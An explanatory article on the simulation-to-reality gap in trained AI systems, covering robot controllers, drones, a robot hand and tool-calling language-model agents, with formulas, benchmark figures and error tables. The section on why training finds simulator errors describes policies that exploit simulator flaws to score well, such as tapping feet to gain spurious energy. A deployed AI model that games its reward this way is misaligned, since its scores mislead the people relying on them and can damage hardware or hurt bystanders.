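# Hollow skills and the simulation-to-reality gap in trained AI systems

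## What the gap is and what is meant by a hollow skill

An AI system can perform well in the artificial setting where engineers train and test it, but badly where people use it. Roboticists call this the simulation-to-reality gap, or sim-to-real gap. For example, a robot controller may learn to walk in a physics engine and then fall over on a real floor. Researchers now use the same term for language models that operate software on someone's behalf. "Hollow skill" has no settled technical definition, but here it means an ability that produces high scores where developers trained or tested it and collapses under changes that leave the task the same. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, for the view that current tests of AI often fail to predict real-world performance.

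Such a system follows a rule that it learns in training rather than one written by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network over many examples or practice runs until the network's outputs score well. When the system learns by acting, the score is a reward, a number that a program issues after each action. For example, the reward is higher when a robot arm brings a mug closer to its shelf and lower when it drops the mug. The learned rule, which turns what the system observes into actions, is called the policy. A language model that reads a customer's message and decides which database to query is also a policy in this sense.

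Practice on real hardware is slow, and a half-trained robot breaks things. Engineers therefore use a simulator, an artificial version of the setting where the system will be used, such as a physics engine for a robot, a mock website for a shopping agent, or a language model that plays the customer. Scientific American reports that AI systems can practise thousands of times faster in virtual environments than humans can in the physical world. To compare finished systems, developers use a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Both simulators and benchmarks cover fewer situations than the real world. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. A benchmark that resembles the training material will not reveal how the shift affects the policy.

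### The reality gap and the performance gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) starts from a standard model of decision-making, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The state of the world at each moment includes details such as where a mug stands, how heavy and slippery it is, and how warm the robot's motors are. The policy picks an action, a transition rule gives the next state, and a reward function scores the step. The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and the action. It is "partially observable" because the policy receives only an observation, such as a camera image, which a sensor model produces from the state. The policy therefore has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, which the system updates from its past observations and actions.

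A simulator is a second process of the same kind, with its own transition rule $T_{\text{sim}}$ and its own sensor model $O_{\text{sim}}$ in place of the real ones. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated process $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the real one $\mathcal{M}_r$. Its two main parts are a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

$$G_{\text{dyn}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

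$$G_{\text{perc}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $D$ is any measure of how dissimilar two probability distributions are. Suppose a certain push slides the mug exactly 10 cm in the simulator and anywhere from 6 to 9 cm on the real table. The dynamics gap averages that mismatch with the mismatches for all the other states and actions that come up in the real world, so simulator errors in situations the robot never reaches don't add to it. But which states and actions come up depends on the policy controlling the real robot, which the formula doesn't specify. The dynamics gap therefore depends on that policy as well as on the two environments.

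The performance gap, by contrast, is explicitly about one policy $\pi$. Its ingredient is the expected return, the total reward over a run, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,\pi(b_t))\Big]$$

where $b_t$ is the belief at step $t$. The performance gap is the absolute difference between the return in simulation and the return in the world:

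$$G_{\text{perf}}(\mathcal{M}_s,\mathcal{M}_r,\pi)=\big|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi)-J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\big|$$

The reality gap can be large while the performance gap is small. A policy that grips every mug firmly may do equally well across a wide range of frictions, so an error in the simulated friction hardly matters. Conversely, a policy can earn a high simulated score by exploiting one error in the physics and then do much worse in reality, even if the simulator is accurate nearly everywhere else. Aljalbout and colleagues warn of this second case. They also hold that a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, and that in practice shrinking the performance gap matters more than shrinking the reality gap.

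### Which policy to deploy

A small performance gap is not enough by itself. In a hypothetical example, an engineer has three policies for the mug task, and no possible policy could succeed more than 90% of the time on the real robot.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality | Performance gap | Shortfall from the best real policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 30 points |
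| B | 85% | 80% | 5 points | 10 points |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 80 points |

If the engineer chooses by simulated score, she picks A and gets 60% in reality. If she chooses by the smallest performance gap, she picks C, which has no gap because it fails nine times in ten both in simulation and in reality. The best policy to deploy is B. This matters because Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising only the performance gap. They can hardly intend to favour C, since their own list of transfer measures opens with the success rate, but C best meets the objective as written.

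Theorists have used a different definition, the one behind the table's last column. Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, and later Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, take the return of the best possible policy in the real world and subtract the real-world return of the learned policy:

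$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{\star}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

This definition ranks B first and C last. Its ranking always matches the ranking by real-world results, because the best possible return is the same for every candidate and the formula does not include the simulated score. Engineers can seldom compute the gap this way for a real robot, since they do not know the best possible return, so the definition is mainly useful in proofs. Chen and colleagues use it to show that domain randomization, or training across many randomly varied simulators, can succeed under mild conditions with no real-world training data.

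The shortfall also shows whether a policy does badly because it is poor or because the task is hard in the real world. If a weak battery leaves the motors without enough power to lift the mug, even the best policy does badly on the real robot. A policy that lifted the mug perfectly in simulation then has a large performance gap but almost no shortfall, and better training would not help.

A high correlation between simulated and real scores does not guarantee that the simulator will identify the best policy either. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a coefficient that measures this correlation across a set of policies, with values near +1 meaning that simulation is a good guide. For A, B and C it is about 0.93, but the simulator still ranks the wrong policy first. The coefficient is high mostly because C performs very badly both in simulation and in reality. A claim that a method "halves the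 sim-to-real gap" therefore means little unless one knows which gap was measured and how well the policy performed in the real world.

### From robots to language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tools. It reads a request, picks a tool such as a weather service, and writes a structured call with the tool's name and input values, which an ordinary program then executes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that the people who build these agents have been rediscovering an old robotics problem. They define the gap as the simulated score minus the real score, so it is negative when a policy does better in the real world than in simulation. They attribute the gap to four elements of the decision process, much as Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, sorted earlier work by state, action,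 transition and reward.

An observation gap is a difference in what the system perceives. For a robot, that may be sensor noise or an object hidden behind another; for an agent, it may be typing errors, irrelevant text, or a request in a language that was rare in training. An action gap is a difference in what the system can do or how accurately its commands take effect. A robot's motors may respond late, or an agent may find two tools with the same name. A transition gap is a difference in how the world responds. The floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a service may time out and return half a reply. A reward gap means that the training score leaves out part of what users want. For example, training an agent only to be correct gives it no incentive to avoid a slow, expensive tool.

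Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, measured the effects of these four. They took 199 single-request tasks from five existing benchmarks and applied 22 kinds of disturbance, each tied to a bug report from deployed software or to a peer-reviewed study. Across 21 models, observation disturbances lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, action disturbances typically by 10 to 20, transition disturbances by about 30 and reward disturbances by about 40. In the reward tests, models often picked a tool whose name suggested it was cheap although its description listed a higher cost. In the transition tests, the first call always returned an error, and the model earned full credit if it then tried again correctly. In 47% of its failures, one 3-billion-parameter model wrote some text and made no second call.

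Real services do not fail on every first call, so the 30-point loss measures the effect of an error when one occurs and overstates the average loss in use. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest systems, although the transition and reward losses did not reliably shrink between 8 and 32 billion. The four-way sorting is also less firm than it looks. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, found disturbances of "tool-output/observation" to be the main bottleneck for their seven models. Part of the apparent conflict with the small observation losses above probably arises because Zhou and colleagues count a garbled tool reply as a transition disturbance and use only typos and paraphrases in their observation tests.

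Neither typos nor paraphrases involve a change of language, and there the observation gap is anything but small. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, took English requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, and translated them into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. They left the tools and their descriptions in English. Liu and colleagues tabulate the resulting error rates:

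| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

A buyer who relied on the English column would choose Granite and rank GPT-5 next to last, even though GPT-5 makes the fewest errors of the five in Chinese. This is the same mistake the engineer made with policy A, but here the data are real.

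Most of the added errors are superficial. Asked in Chinese for the weather in New York, a model picks the right tool and city but writes the city's name in Chinese characters, when the interface expects English. The Igbo results also suggest that poor comprehension isn't the main problem. The models had the least training text in Igbo, yet every model did better in Igbo than in Chinese. Luo and colleagues found that models seldom copy Igbo words into a call, and that the remaining errors in Igbo are more often real misunderstandings. When the researchers translated a request but left its key terms in English, several models, including GPT-5, made fewer errors, in some cases no more than with the all-English request.

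Telling models to write values in English helped, but they complied inconsistently. Translating the request into English beforehand helped more but still did not restore English-level results, partly because translation introduces synonyms and the scoring requires an exact match. Changing the policy looks more promising. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on worked examples substantially reduces the same failure.

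### When a skill counts as hollow

Qwen3-Next-80B goes from about 95% correct calls in English to about 54% in Chinese. Whether its tool calling is therefore a hollow skill depends on judgements that the phrase leaves open. For the person asking about the weather, the task is the same in either language. For the program that executes the call, the Chinese request brings in an extra step, translating a value, that the English request never needed, and the standard prompt in the experiment did not mention it. Nor is there an agreed threshold for "collapse". Policy A's fall from 95% to 60% might qualify or might not. Policy C certainly does not, since it had no skill to begin with, and neither does the robot with the sagging battery, because no rule, however well learned, would have lifted the mug. (Developers also use "skill" for a text file of instructions that an agent loads while working,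 as The Decoder describes; that is an unrelated sense.)

A clearer case comes from earlier systems. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, programs that had outscored people on a reading test did worse when Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant but confusing sentence to each passage, while human readers did as well as before. The questions and their answers had not changed, so it is hard to argue that the task had. Zhou and colleagues' tests indicate that more recent models withstand at least some surface changes much better, since typos and paraphrases caused only small losses in performance.

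There are three possible explanations when a system fails in this way. The simulator may have left out something that matters in use, as English-only practice leaves out requests in Chinese. The system may have learned a shortcut that training rewarded, perhaps copying the user's own words into the call, which gives the right result in English and the wrong one in Chinese. Or the test may have lacked construct validity, meaning it did not measure the ability people thought it measured. English-only requests may have made the models look more capable than they were, and exact matching may have failed calls that a less strict service would have accepted. The tool-calling result fits all three explanations, so we cannot tell from the error rates alone which is correct. It is a separate question whether a system that made every call correctly, in every language, would understand what it was doing.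 Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what more, if anything, understanding would require.

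## The view that the simulator is at fault: making it match the world

The oldest explanation for a skill that disappears outside training is that the simulator did not match the real world. A policy adapts to the physics it is trained on, so a robot that learned to walk on a simulated floor with too much grip will slip on a real one, even if the learning itself went perfectly. On this view, engineers should correct the simulator and train again.

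In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that work well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on physical ones, because real sensing and movement are so hard to simulate. He also thought that people who worked only in simulation would spend their effort on problems that never come up on a real robot.

Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested the warning in *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995). They built a simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, and set its parameters from measurements of the real machine. They then used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best candidates over many generations, to produce neural networks that avoided obstacles or steered towards a light. They did this with no random noise in the simulation, with about as much as they had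 measured on the robot, and with twice that much. On the real Khepera, the networks evolved with realistic noise behaved almost as they had in simulation. The match was worse at the other two settings. A controller evolved without noise can rely on sensor readings that repeat exactly, while one evolved with too much can come to depend on random jolts, perhaps to get out of a corner, that the real motors don't produce.

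So a careful simulator could produce controllers that worked, at least for a slow robot with two wheels and a handful of sensors.

### What simulators get wrong

Arms, legged machines and drones are much harder to simulate than a Khepera. Aljalbout and colleagues catalogue the errors, and these are some of the main ones:

| Source of error | What simulators commonly assume | What real hardware does |
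|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Objects touch at points, and friction follows a simplified rule | Surfaces deform, and a contact switches between sticking, slipping and separating |
| Flexible parts | Links are rigid and joints are ideal | Links bend and vibrate, and joints have play in them |
| Motors | Torque (turning force) appears at once, in proportion to the command | Torque lags behind, and very small commands may produce no motion |
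| Battery | Full power is always available | Voltage drops under load, and also varies with temperature and age |
| Sensors | Errors are random, with a fixed spread | Errors depend on distance, lighting, motion and earlier errors |
| Communication | Messages always arrive on time | Messages arrive late or not at all |

An error in simulating the battery can appear during sudden movements. A motor's torque depends on the voltage it receives, and a sudden movement draws enough current to lower that voltage, so the robot loses torque just when the policy commands the most. Delay is hard to model because manufacturers put filters and protective limits between the policy's command and the motor. They often don't let customers inspect that software, so an engineer may not know what to simulate.

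Even with the right equations, a simulator makes errors when it solves them, because it advances time in small steps. Suppose it treats the contact between a robot's foot and the floor as a stiff, frictionless spring. The simplest method, Euler's, holds speed and force constant during each step of length $\Delta t$. For a spring with natural frequency $\omega$, the energy then grows at every step:

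$$E_{k+1}=(1+\omega^2\Delta t^2)\,E_k$$

A real spring would not gain energy. With $\omega$ at 100 radians per second and steps of one millisecond, the simulated energy rises by 1% per step. A bounce lasts about 31 steps, so the foot leaves the floor with about a third more energy than it had on landing. Modern physics engines generally use more stable methods. Smaller steps reduce the error further but slow the simulation.

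### Why training finds the errors

Even if errors like these help a policy about as often as they hurt it, training favors behavior that exploits the helpful ones, because it keeps whatever scores well. If tapping the feet against the floor wrongly adds energy, a policy rewarded for speed can learn to tap its feet.

The effect does not depend on any particular error. Let $\varepsilon(\pi)$ be the amount by which the simulator overrates a policy $\pi$, so that its simulated score is its real score plus $\varepsilon(\pi)$. Call the policy with the highest simulated score $\hat\pi$ and the one with the highest real score $\pi^{\star}$. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^{\star}$ in simulation, it follows that

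$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^{\star})-J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon(\pi^{\star})$$

The left side is what the engineer loses by trusting the simulator, and it can't be negative. The simulator must therefore overrate the policy she picks at least as much as it overrates the best one. Among the three mug policies from the previous section, the simulator overrates A by 35 points and B by 5. The difference of 30 points is the most she could lose by choosing A over B, and she actually loses 20. Searching through more policies raises the chance of finding one that the simulator badly overrates. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy that exploits a simulator's errors may damage a physical robot or hurt people nearby.

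A policy can exploit a simulator even when the simulator has no bugs. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly a small drone through narrow gaps using camera images, the drone's tilt and the policy's previous command. In a simulator with fixed physics, such a policy can estimate the drone's position largely from its past commands and make little use of the camera. A real drone that receives the same commands ends up somewhere slightly different. The researchers therefore pushed the simulated drone with random forces that the policy could not observe directly, which made it harder for the policy to do without the images.

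### Measuring the real robot

The most direct remedy is system identification, which means measuring the real system in order to set the simulator's parameters. Engineers record the commands that a real robot receives and the states it passes through. They then start the simulator from the same state, feed it the identical commands, and compare the two paths. Aljalbout and colleagues call the average squared distance between them the offline replay error:

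$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\|^2$$

The engineers adjust friction, mass, delay and other parameters until the error is small, and some do this again each time they have new data from the real robot. The policy can't react during the replay, so small differences can build up that a policy with a working camera would have corrected. The replay also tests the simulator only on the recorded movements, so engineers can learn little from a log of slow walking about how the simulator handles a jump.

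Different parameters can also fit the same recording. Suppose an arm pushes a block across a table at constant speed. The required force is $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs 3.9 newtons, and so does a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.2. Both settings reproduce the push exactly. But if the robot then has to lift the block, one simulator predicts that it will need 9.8 newtons and the other 19.6. The engineer has to find a movement that distinguishes the two settings, such as lifting the block. Some researchers have trained robots to look for such movements.

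Wu and colleagues had to deal with the battery problem directly. Their policy requests a certain thrust, but the drone's flight controller accepts only a throttle setting $u$ between 0 and 1, and the same throttle produces less thrust as the battery runs down. They assumed the following relation, where $V$ is the battery voltage and the three $\lambda$s are constants to be found:

$$T=\lambda_1V^{\lambda_2}\big(\lambda_3u^2+(1-\lambda_3)u\big)$$

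To find the constants, they attached increasingly heavy weights to the drone, made it hover, and recorded throttle and voltage until the battery was empty. A hovering drone's thrust equals its weight, so $T$ was known for each recording. On the real drone, the fitted relation converts the requested thrust into the right throttle for the current voltage. This makes the real drone behave more like the simulated one without changing the simulator.

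The team did include delay in the simulator. They modelled the flight controller's response as an average of several past commands, starting a few time steps back, and fitted it to real data. They also measured how long the camera took to deliver an image and how long the network took to choose an action. For rotation, the controller's delay was only about 20 milliseconds, partly because the policy requests rotation rates and leaves the individual motors to the flight controller. Choosing the right level of command can spare engineers a good deal of simulation. Slower movement also makes delays and modelling errors matter less, but a slow drone would be no use for this task.

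### Learning what the equations leave out

System identification finds the best parameter values for a given set of equations, but if the equations describe a rigid arm and the real arm is soft, no values will be right. Engineers can then train a neural network on real measurements to model what the equations leave out.

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, did this for the joints of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Each joint combines a spring with a motor that has its own electronics and control software, and the combination is difficult to describe in equations. The researchers recorded the real joints in motion and trained a network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. They put this actuator model into an otherwise conventional physics simulator and trained policies there. With no further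 training, the policies enabled the real robot to follow speed commands, run faster than it had before, and get back on its feet after a fall. Aljalbout and colleagues report that controllers trained in simulation have since enabled four-legged robots to cross difficult terrain and two-legged robots to walk.

A residual model learns to predict the difference between the simulator's prediction and what the real robot does, and this correction is added to the simulator's prediction. One such network adds corrective forces to a simulation of a soft arm driven by air pressure. Other methods correct the robot's actions instead. After a controller is trained in simulation, a second network converts its commands into ones that produce the same movements on the real robot.

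Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used residual models for Swift, the racing drone in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. After training a policy in simulation, they flew the real drone while an external tracking system recorded its true position. From these flights they built one model of the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and another of the forces the simulator missed. They then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. Swift raced three human champions, won most of the races and recorded the fastest race time.

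These results are the best evidence for the view that engineers should fix the simulator. But Swift's corrections came from the same drone and track used in the race, and a residual model has no data about situations the robot has never been in. If further training takes the policy into such situations, the correction may be wrong there, and the policy can exploit that error like any other in the simulator. Drone racing is also a fairly forgiving test. Wu and colleagues point out that it constrains only the drone's position, and loosely, whereas flying through a narrow gap also requires the right tilt at the right moment.

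### Rebuilding scenes and learning whole simulators

A robot also needs a simulated room with the right objects in it. Software can now build a three-dimensional scene from ordinary photographs or video and render it realistically from new viewpoints. Recovering how things move is harder. If nobody opens a cupboard door in the footage, the software has to estimate where the hinge is and how far the door swings. Aljalbout and colleagues call current methods for inferring such joints a reasonable starting point, but say a considerable gap remains.

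A more radical approach replaces the physics engine with a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what happens next from what the robot senses and does. Some predict video frames, while others, often called world models, predict a more compact internal description. Because learned simulators can train on real recordings, they could in principle have a smaller reality gap than hand-written physics.

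Learned simulators make a different kind of error. The network uses each prediction as the input for the next, so mistakes accumulate. If a position error starts at 1 mm and grows by 5% per step, it reaches about 13 cm after a hundred steps. Contact makes this worse because a few millimetres can determine whether a gripper touches a mug, and everything afterwards depends on whether it does. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, video models have trouble keeping a scene physically plausible and consistent over time, and world models generalise poorly to new environments and need a great deal of data. If a video model shows a mug rising whenever the gripper closes near it, a policy trained on that video could learn a grasp that never touches the mug. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still lists reliable prediction over long and complex processes among the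 open challenges for world models.

### When is the simulator to blame?

A robot can also fail in the real world for reasons unrelated to the simulator. *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish these failures from sim-to-real gaps. The robot plans with a model, trained in simulation, that predicts the result of each action as a relation between objects, such as "the cup is in the box". When the real result differs from the prediction, the robot rebuilds the scene in simulation and repeats the failed action there. If the simulated cup misses the box as the real one did, the simulator was right and the model's prediction was wrong. If the simulated cup lands in the box, the failure counts as a sim-to-real gap.

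This check is useful because it makes the roboticists' claim testable in individual cases. But it depends on a good reconstruction, and a camera cannot measure a cup's weight. It also assumes that the robot isn't broken and that nobody has disturbed the scene.

The drone study contains failures whose cause is harder to identify. The drone measures 38 cm by 10 cm. Most of the gaps are 60 cm by 20 cm, so a centred drone has 5 cm to spare on either side of its short dimension. Wu and colleagues first trained a policy that received the drone's exact speed and the exact position of the gap's edges, which a simulator can supply. They then trained a second policy to imitate it using only the camera images, tilt and previous command that the real drone would have. With a single physical gap, the drone got through 29 times out of 30 when the gap was tilted sideways by 60° or less, and 27 out of 30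 at steeper angles.

The researchers also built tracks with several gaps in a row. On one, the second gap is about 1.35 m behind the first and 65 cm to the side, and the third is 1.4 m beyond the second, back in line with the first. The first and third gaps tilt about 45° one way and the second about 30° the other, so the drone has to move sideways and roll sharply between them. In simulation, a policy given the drone's exact state got through all three in 94.5% of runs.

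Some policies that complete this track in simulation fail on the real drone at the second or third gap. To avoid breaking hardware, the researchers recorded these failures with the real drone flying in an empty space. External cameras track the drone, and a computer draws the gap it would have seen from its current position. A collision means that the recorded path crosses the place where the frame would have been. In the examples shown, the drone hits one of the short edges.

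After the first gap, the positions and speeds of the real and simulated drones showed no significant difference, so a gradual drift away from the simulated path can't fully explain failures later on the track. Wu and colleagues suggest two other causes. The first is the policy's memory. The network can't measure the drone's speed directly, so it keeps a running summary of past images and commands, which plays the role of the belief $b_t$ in the previous section. Two drones at the same place and speed can have different summaries because their earlier images and responses differed slightly. The second is that a drone leaving one gap has few ways to line up for the next, so a small flaw in the policy that would not matter at a single gap becomes decisive.

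The researchers did not test either suggestion. They also give no failure rate, and they describe performance on their multi-gap tracks as highly repeatable overall, so the failures may be uncommon. Because the computer drew the images, the look of real camera footage cannot have caused these crashes. The remaining possible causes are the drone's movements, the timing, the tracking and the policy itself.

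By the test in *Fail2Progress*, this is a sim-to-real gap, since the policy succeeds in simulation and fails in reality. But if the second suggestion is right, the policy was only just good enough for the simulated track, and a better policy trained in the same simulator might have avoided the crash. The case also shows a weakness in checking a simulator by comparing paths, because an engineer who compared the flights just after the first gap would have found a good match and no sign of the later crash.

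### Does the simulator have to be exact?

The obvious objection to these remedies is that they can never be complete. Turbulent air is chaotic, so differences too small to measure soon lead to different outcomes, and even perfect equations could not reproduce a particular gust. Robots also change after engineers measure them, as gears wear and motors heat up. Extra accuracy also takes more computing time, which undermines the main reason for using a simulator.

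Roboticists reply that the policy only has to tolerate the errors that remain, and the inequality above supports them. If a simulator overrates every policy by the same 20 points, the right side is zero and the engineer still picks the best policy. The engineer can go wrong only when the simulator scores a worse policy above a better one. Aljalbout and colleagues cite supporting experiments. In one, models that were accurate mainly in the situations where a robot earns high rewards led to better control than models that were equally accurate everywhere. In another, researchers got better control by tuning a simulator's physical parameters for that purpose than by using the most probable values.

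Feedback is a large part of the reason. If a push moves a mug 8 cm when the simulator predicted 10, a policy that can see the mug will push again. Wu and colleagues found that on two of their three-gap tracks, the difference between real and simulated flights generally stayed bounded. Their drone also flew through gaps that people held and moved during the flight, although it had trained only on stationary ones.

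How much error a policy can tolerate depends on the task. Huang and colleagues deliberately use rough simulations, which they can generate quickly from a single failure, because a cup that lands anywhere in the box counts as a success. A drone with 5 cm of clearance can tolerate less error, especially at higher speeds. When Wu and colleagues raised the speed limit, the real drone performed worse, and they settled on 4 metres per second.

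Careful measurement alone did not give their drone enough tolerance. The team had already calibrated thrust and delay, but when they left out either the random pushes or the random variation in the controller's response while training the camera-based policy, its success rate at gaps tilted by 60° and 80° dropped sharply.

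## Training in many varied simulations and adapting on real hardware

Domain randomization applies the idea behind the drone's random pushes to almost everything an engineer can vary in a simulation, such as friction, masses, delays or lighting. Training keeps the behavior that works across these variations. The engineer hopes that the policy will also work in the real world, even though no single simulation matches it. Engineers can do the same for language-model agents by varying their mock tools and simulated customers.

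In symbols, training looks for the network settings $\theta$ that solve

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)\big]$$

where $\xi$ is a list of simulator settings, $p$ is the distribution from which the program draws them, and $J$ is the policy's expected return in the resulting world. The engineer chooses $p$, and a lot depends on that choice. Because the objective is an average, training will sacrifice rare worlds for a small gain in common ones. Suppose 99% of the simulated floors are dry and 1% are wet. A fast gait that earns 100 on dry floors and nothing on wet ones averages 99, and so beats a careful gait that earns 95 on both. If the real floor is wet, the engineer ends up with the wrong gait, even though training included wet floors. *Physical AI* warns of this, and also of the opposite mistake, since very broad ranges tend to produce overcautious policies.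 It advises engineers to redraw each setting as often as the real quantity changes. An object keeps its mass throughout a run, for example, but sensor noise differs with every reading.

Nick Jakobi, who helped build the Khepera simulator, proposed a forerunner of this approach in 1997. According to the survey *Bridging the Simulation-to-Reality Gap*, he recommended minimal simulations, in which the engineer identifies the features of sensing and movement that a simulator can reproduce reliably and chooses carefully where to add noise. Jakobi wrapped the unreliable features in an "envelope of noise", varying them so much between trials that a controller relying on them would fail. Unlike the doubled noise that had hurt the earlier Khepera controllers, a setting that changes only between trials gives a controller no random jolts to exploit.

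### Random textures and a robot hand

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to vision by training a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, quite unrealistic textures. On real camera images the network was accurate to 1.5 cm, even with distracting objects in view or the target partly hidden, and a robot used it to pick objects out of clutter. They suggested that, with enough variety in training, the real world may be "just another variation" for the network. Realism still has some value, since in a later comparison described in *Bridging the Simulation-to-Reality Gap*, a small number of high-quality images consistently worked better than a large number of crude ones.

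Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to movement in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). They trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block. The simulator was only a rough match for the hand. It applied torque directly to the joints, while the real hand pulls them with tendons, and it treated soft fingertips as rigid. The researchers therefore randomized the physics before every run, multiplying masses by 0.5 to 1.5, friction by 0.7 to 1.3 and joint damping by 0.3 to 3. They also delayed commands, pushed the block at random, and occasionally froze a fingertip's reported position, because the real tracking system sometimes loses sight of a marker. They left out the hand's touch sensors, whose readings vary with temperature and air pressure in ways they could not easily simulate.

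The policy averaged 18.8 successful turns in a row on the real hand, out of a possible 50. But when the team put the same policy back on the hand in 2019, after changes to the hardware, it averaged only 4.0. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, then trained a new policy in the updated simulator with the old ranges, and it did no better:

| Policy for turning the block | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
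|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original results | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| Same policy on the 2019 hardware | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, equal training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The researchers think the manually chosen ranges failed because they had not been freshly tuned. Their 2018 result had taken months of adjusting the randomization and testing it on the robot. The method was meant to keep the policy from depending on one particular environment, but it had needed considerable tuning to a specific robot hand.

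Their remedy was automatic domain randomization, an algorithm that chooses the ranges during training. Every setting starts at a single value, which for the physics comes from measurements of the real robot. The algorithm repeatedly picks one setting, fixes it at the upper or lower end of its current range, draws all the others at random, and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the end outwards by a fixed step, and if the average is below a low threshold, it moves the end back in. The simulations therefore become more varied only as fast as the policy learns to handle them. Training was much slower when the researchers used wide ranges from the start.

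To measure the variety, they averaged the logarithm of the range's width over all $d$ settings:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\big)$$

where $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the two ends of the range for setting $i$. The best block-turning policy reached 0.393, while the figure for the hand-chosen ranges was at most −0.348. The automatic ranges were therefore at least twice as wide on (geometric) average, since $e^{0.741}\approx2.1$.

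The policies in the third and fourth rows of the table have the same network design and trained for about two weeks each. An engineer who chose between them by simulated score would pick the one that averages 2.7 on the real hand over the one that averages 13.3. The simulated test drew its worlds from the hand-chosen ranges, so it favoured the policy that had trained on those ranges. Each real average comes from only ten trials, but the difference is large.

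### The Rubik's cube results

The OpenAI team then trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An ordinary solving program chose the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out, by rotating the top face or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. Each trial ran one fixed scramble of 26 face rotations and 17 flips, starting from a solved cube, which is about as hard for the hand as solving it. Every policy had ten trials on the real hand:

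| Policy | How it sensed the faces | Completed 15 face rotations | Completed all 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 3 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, widest | Sensors inside the cube | 6 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, widest | Cameras only | 2 | 0 |

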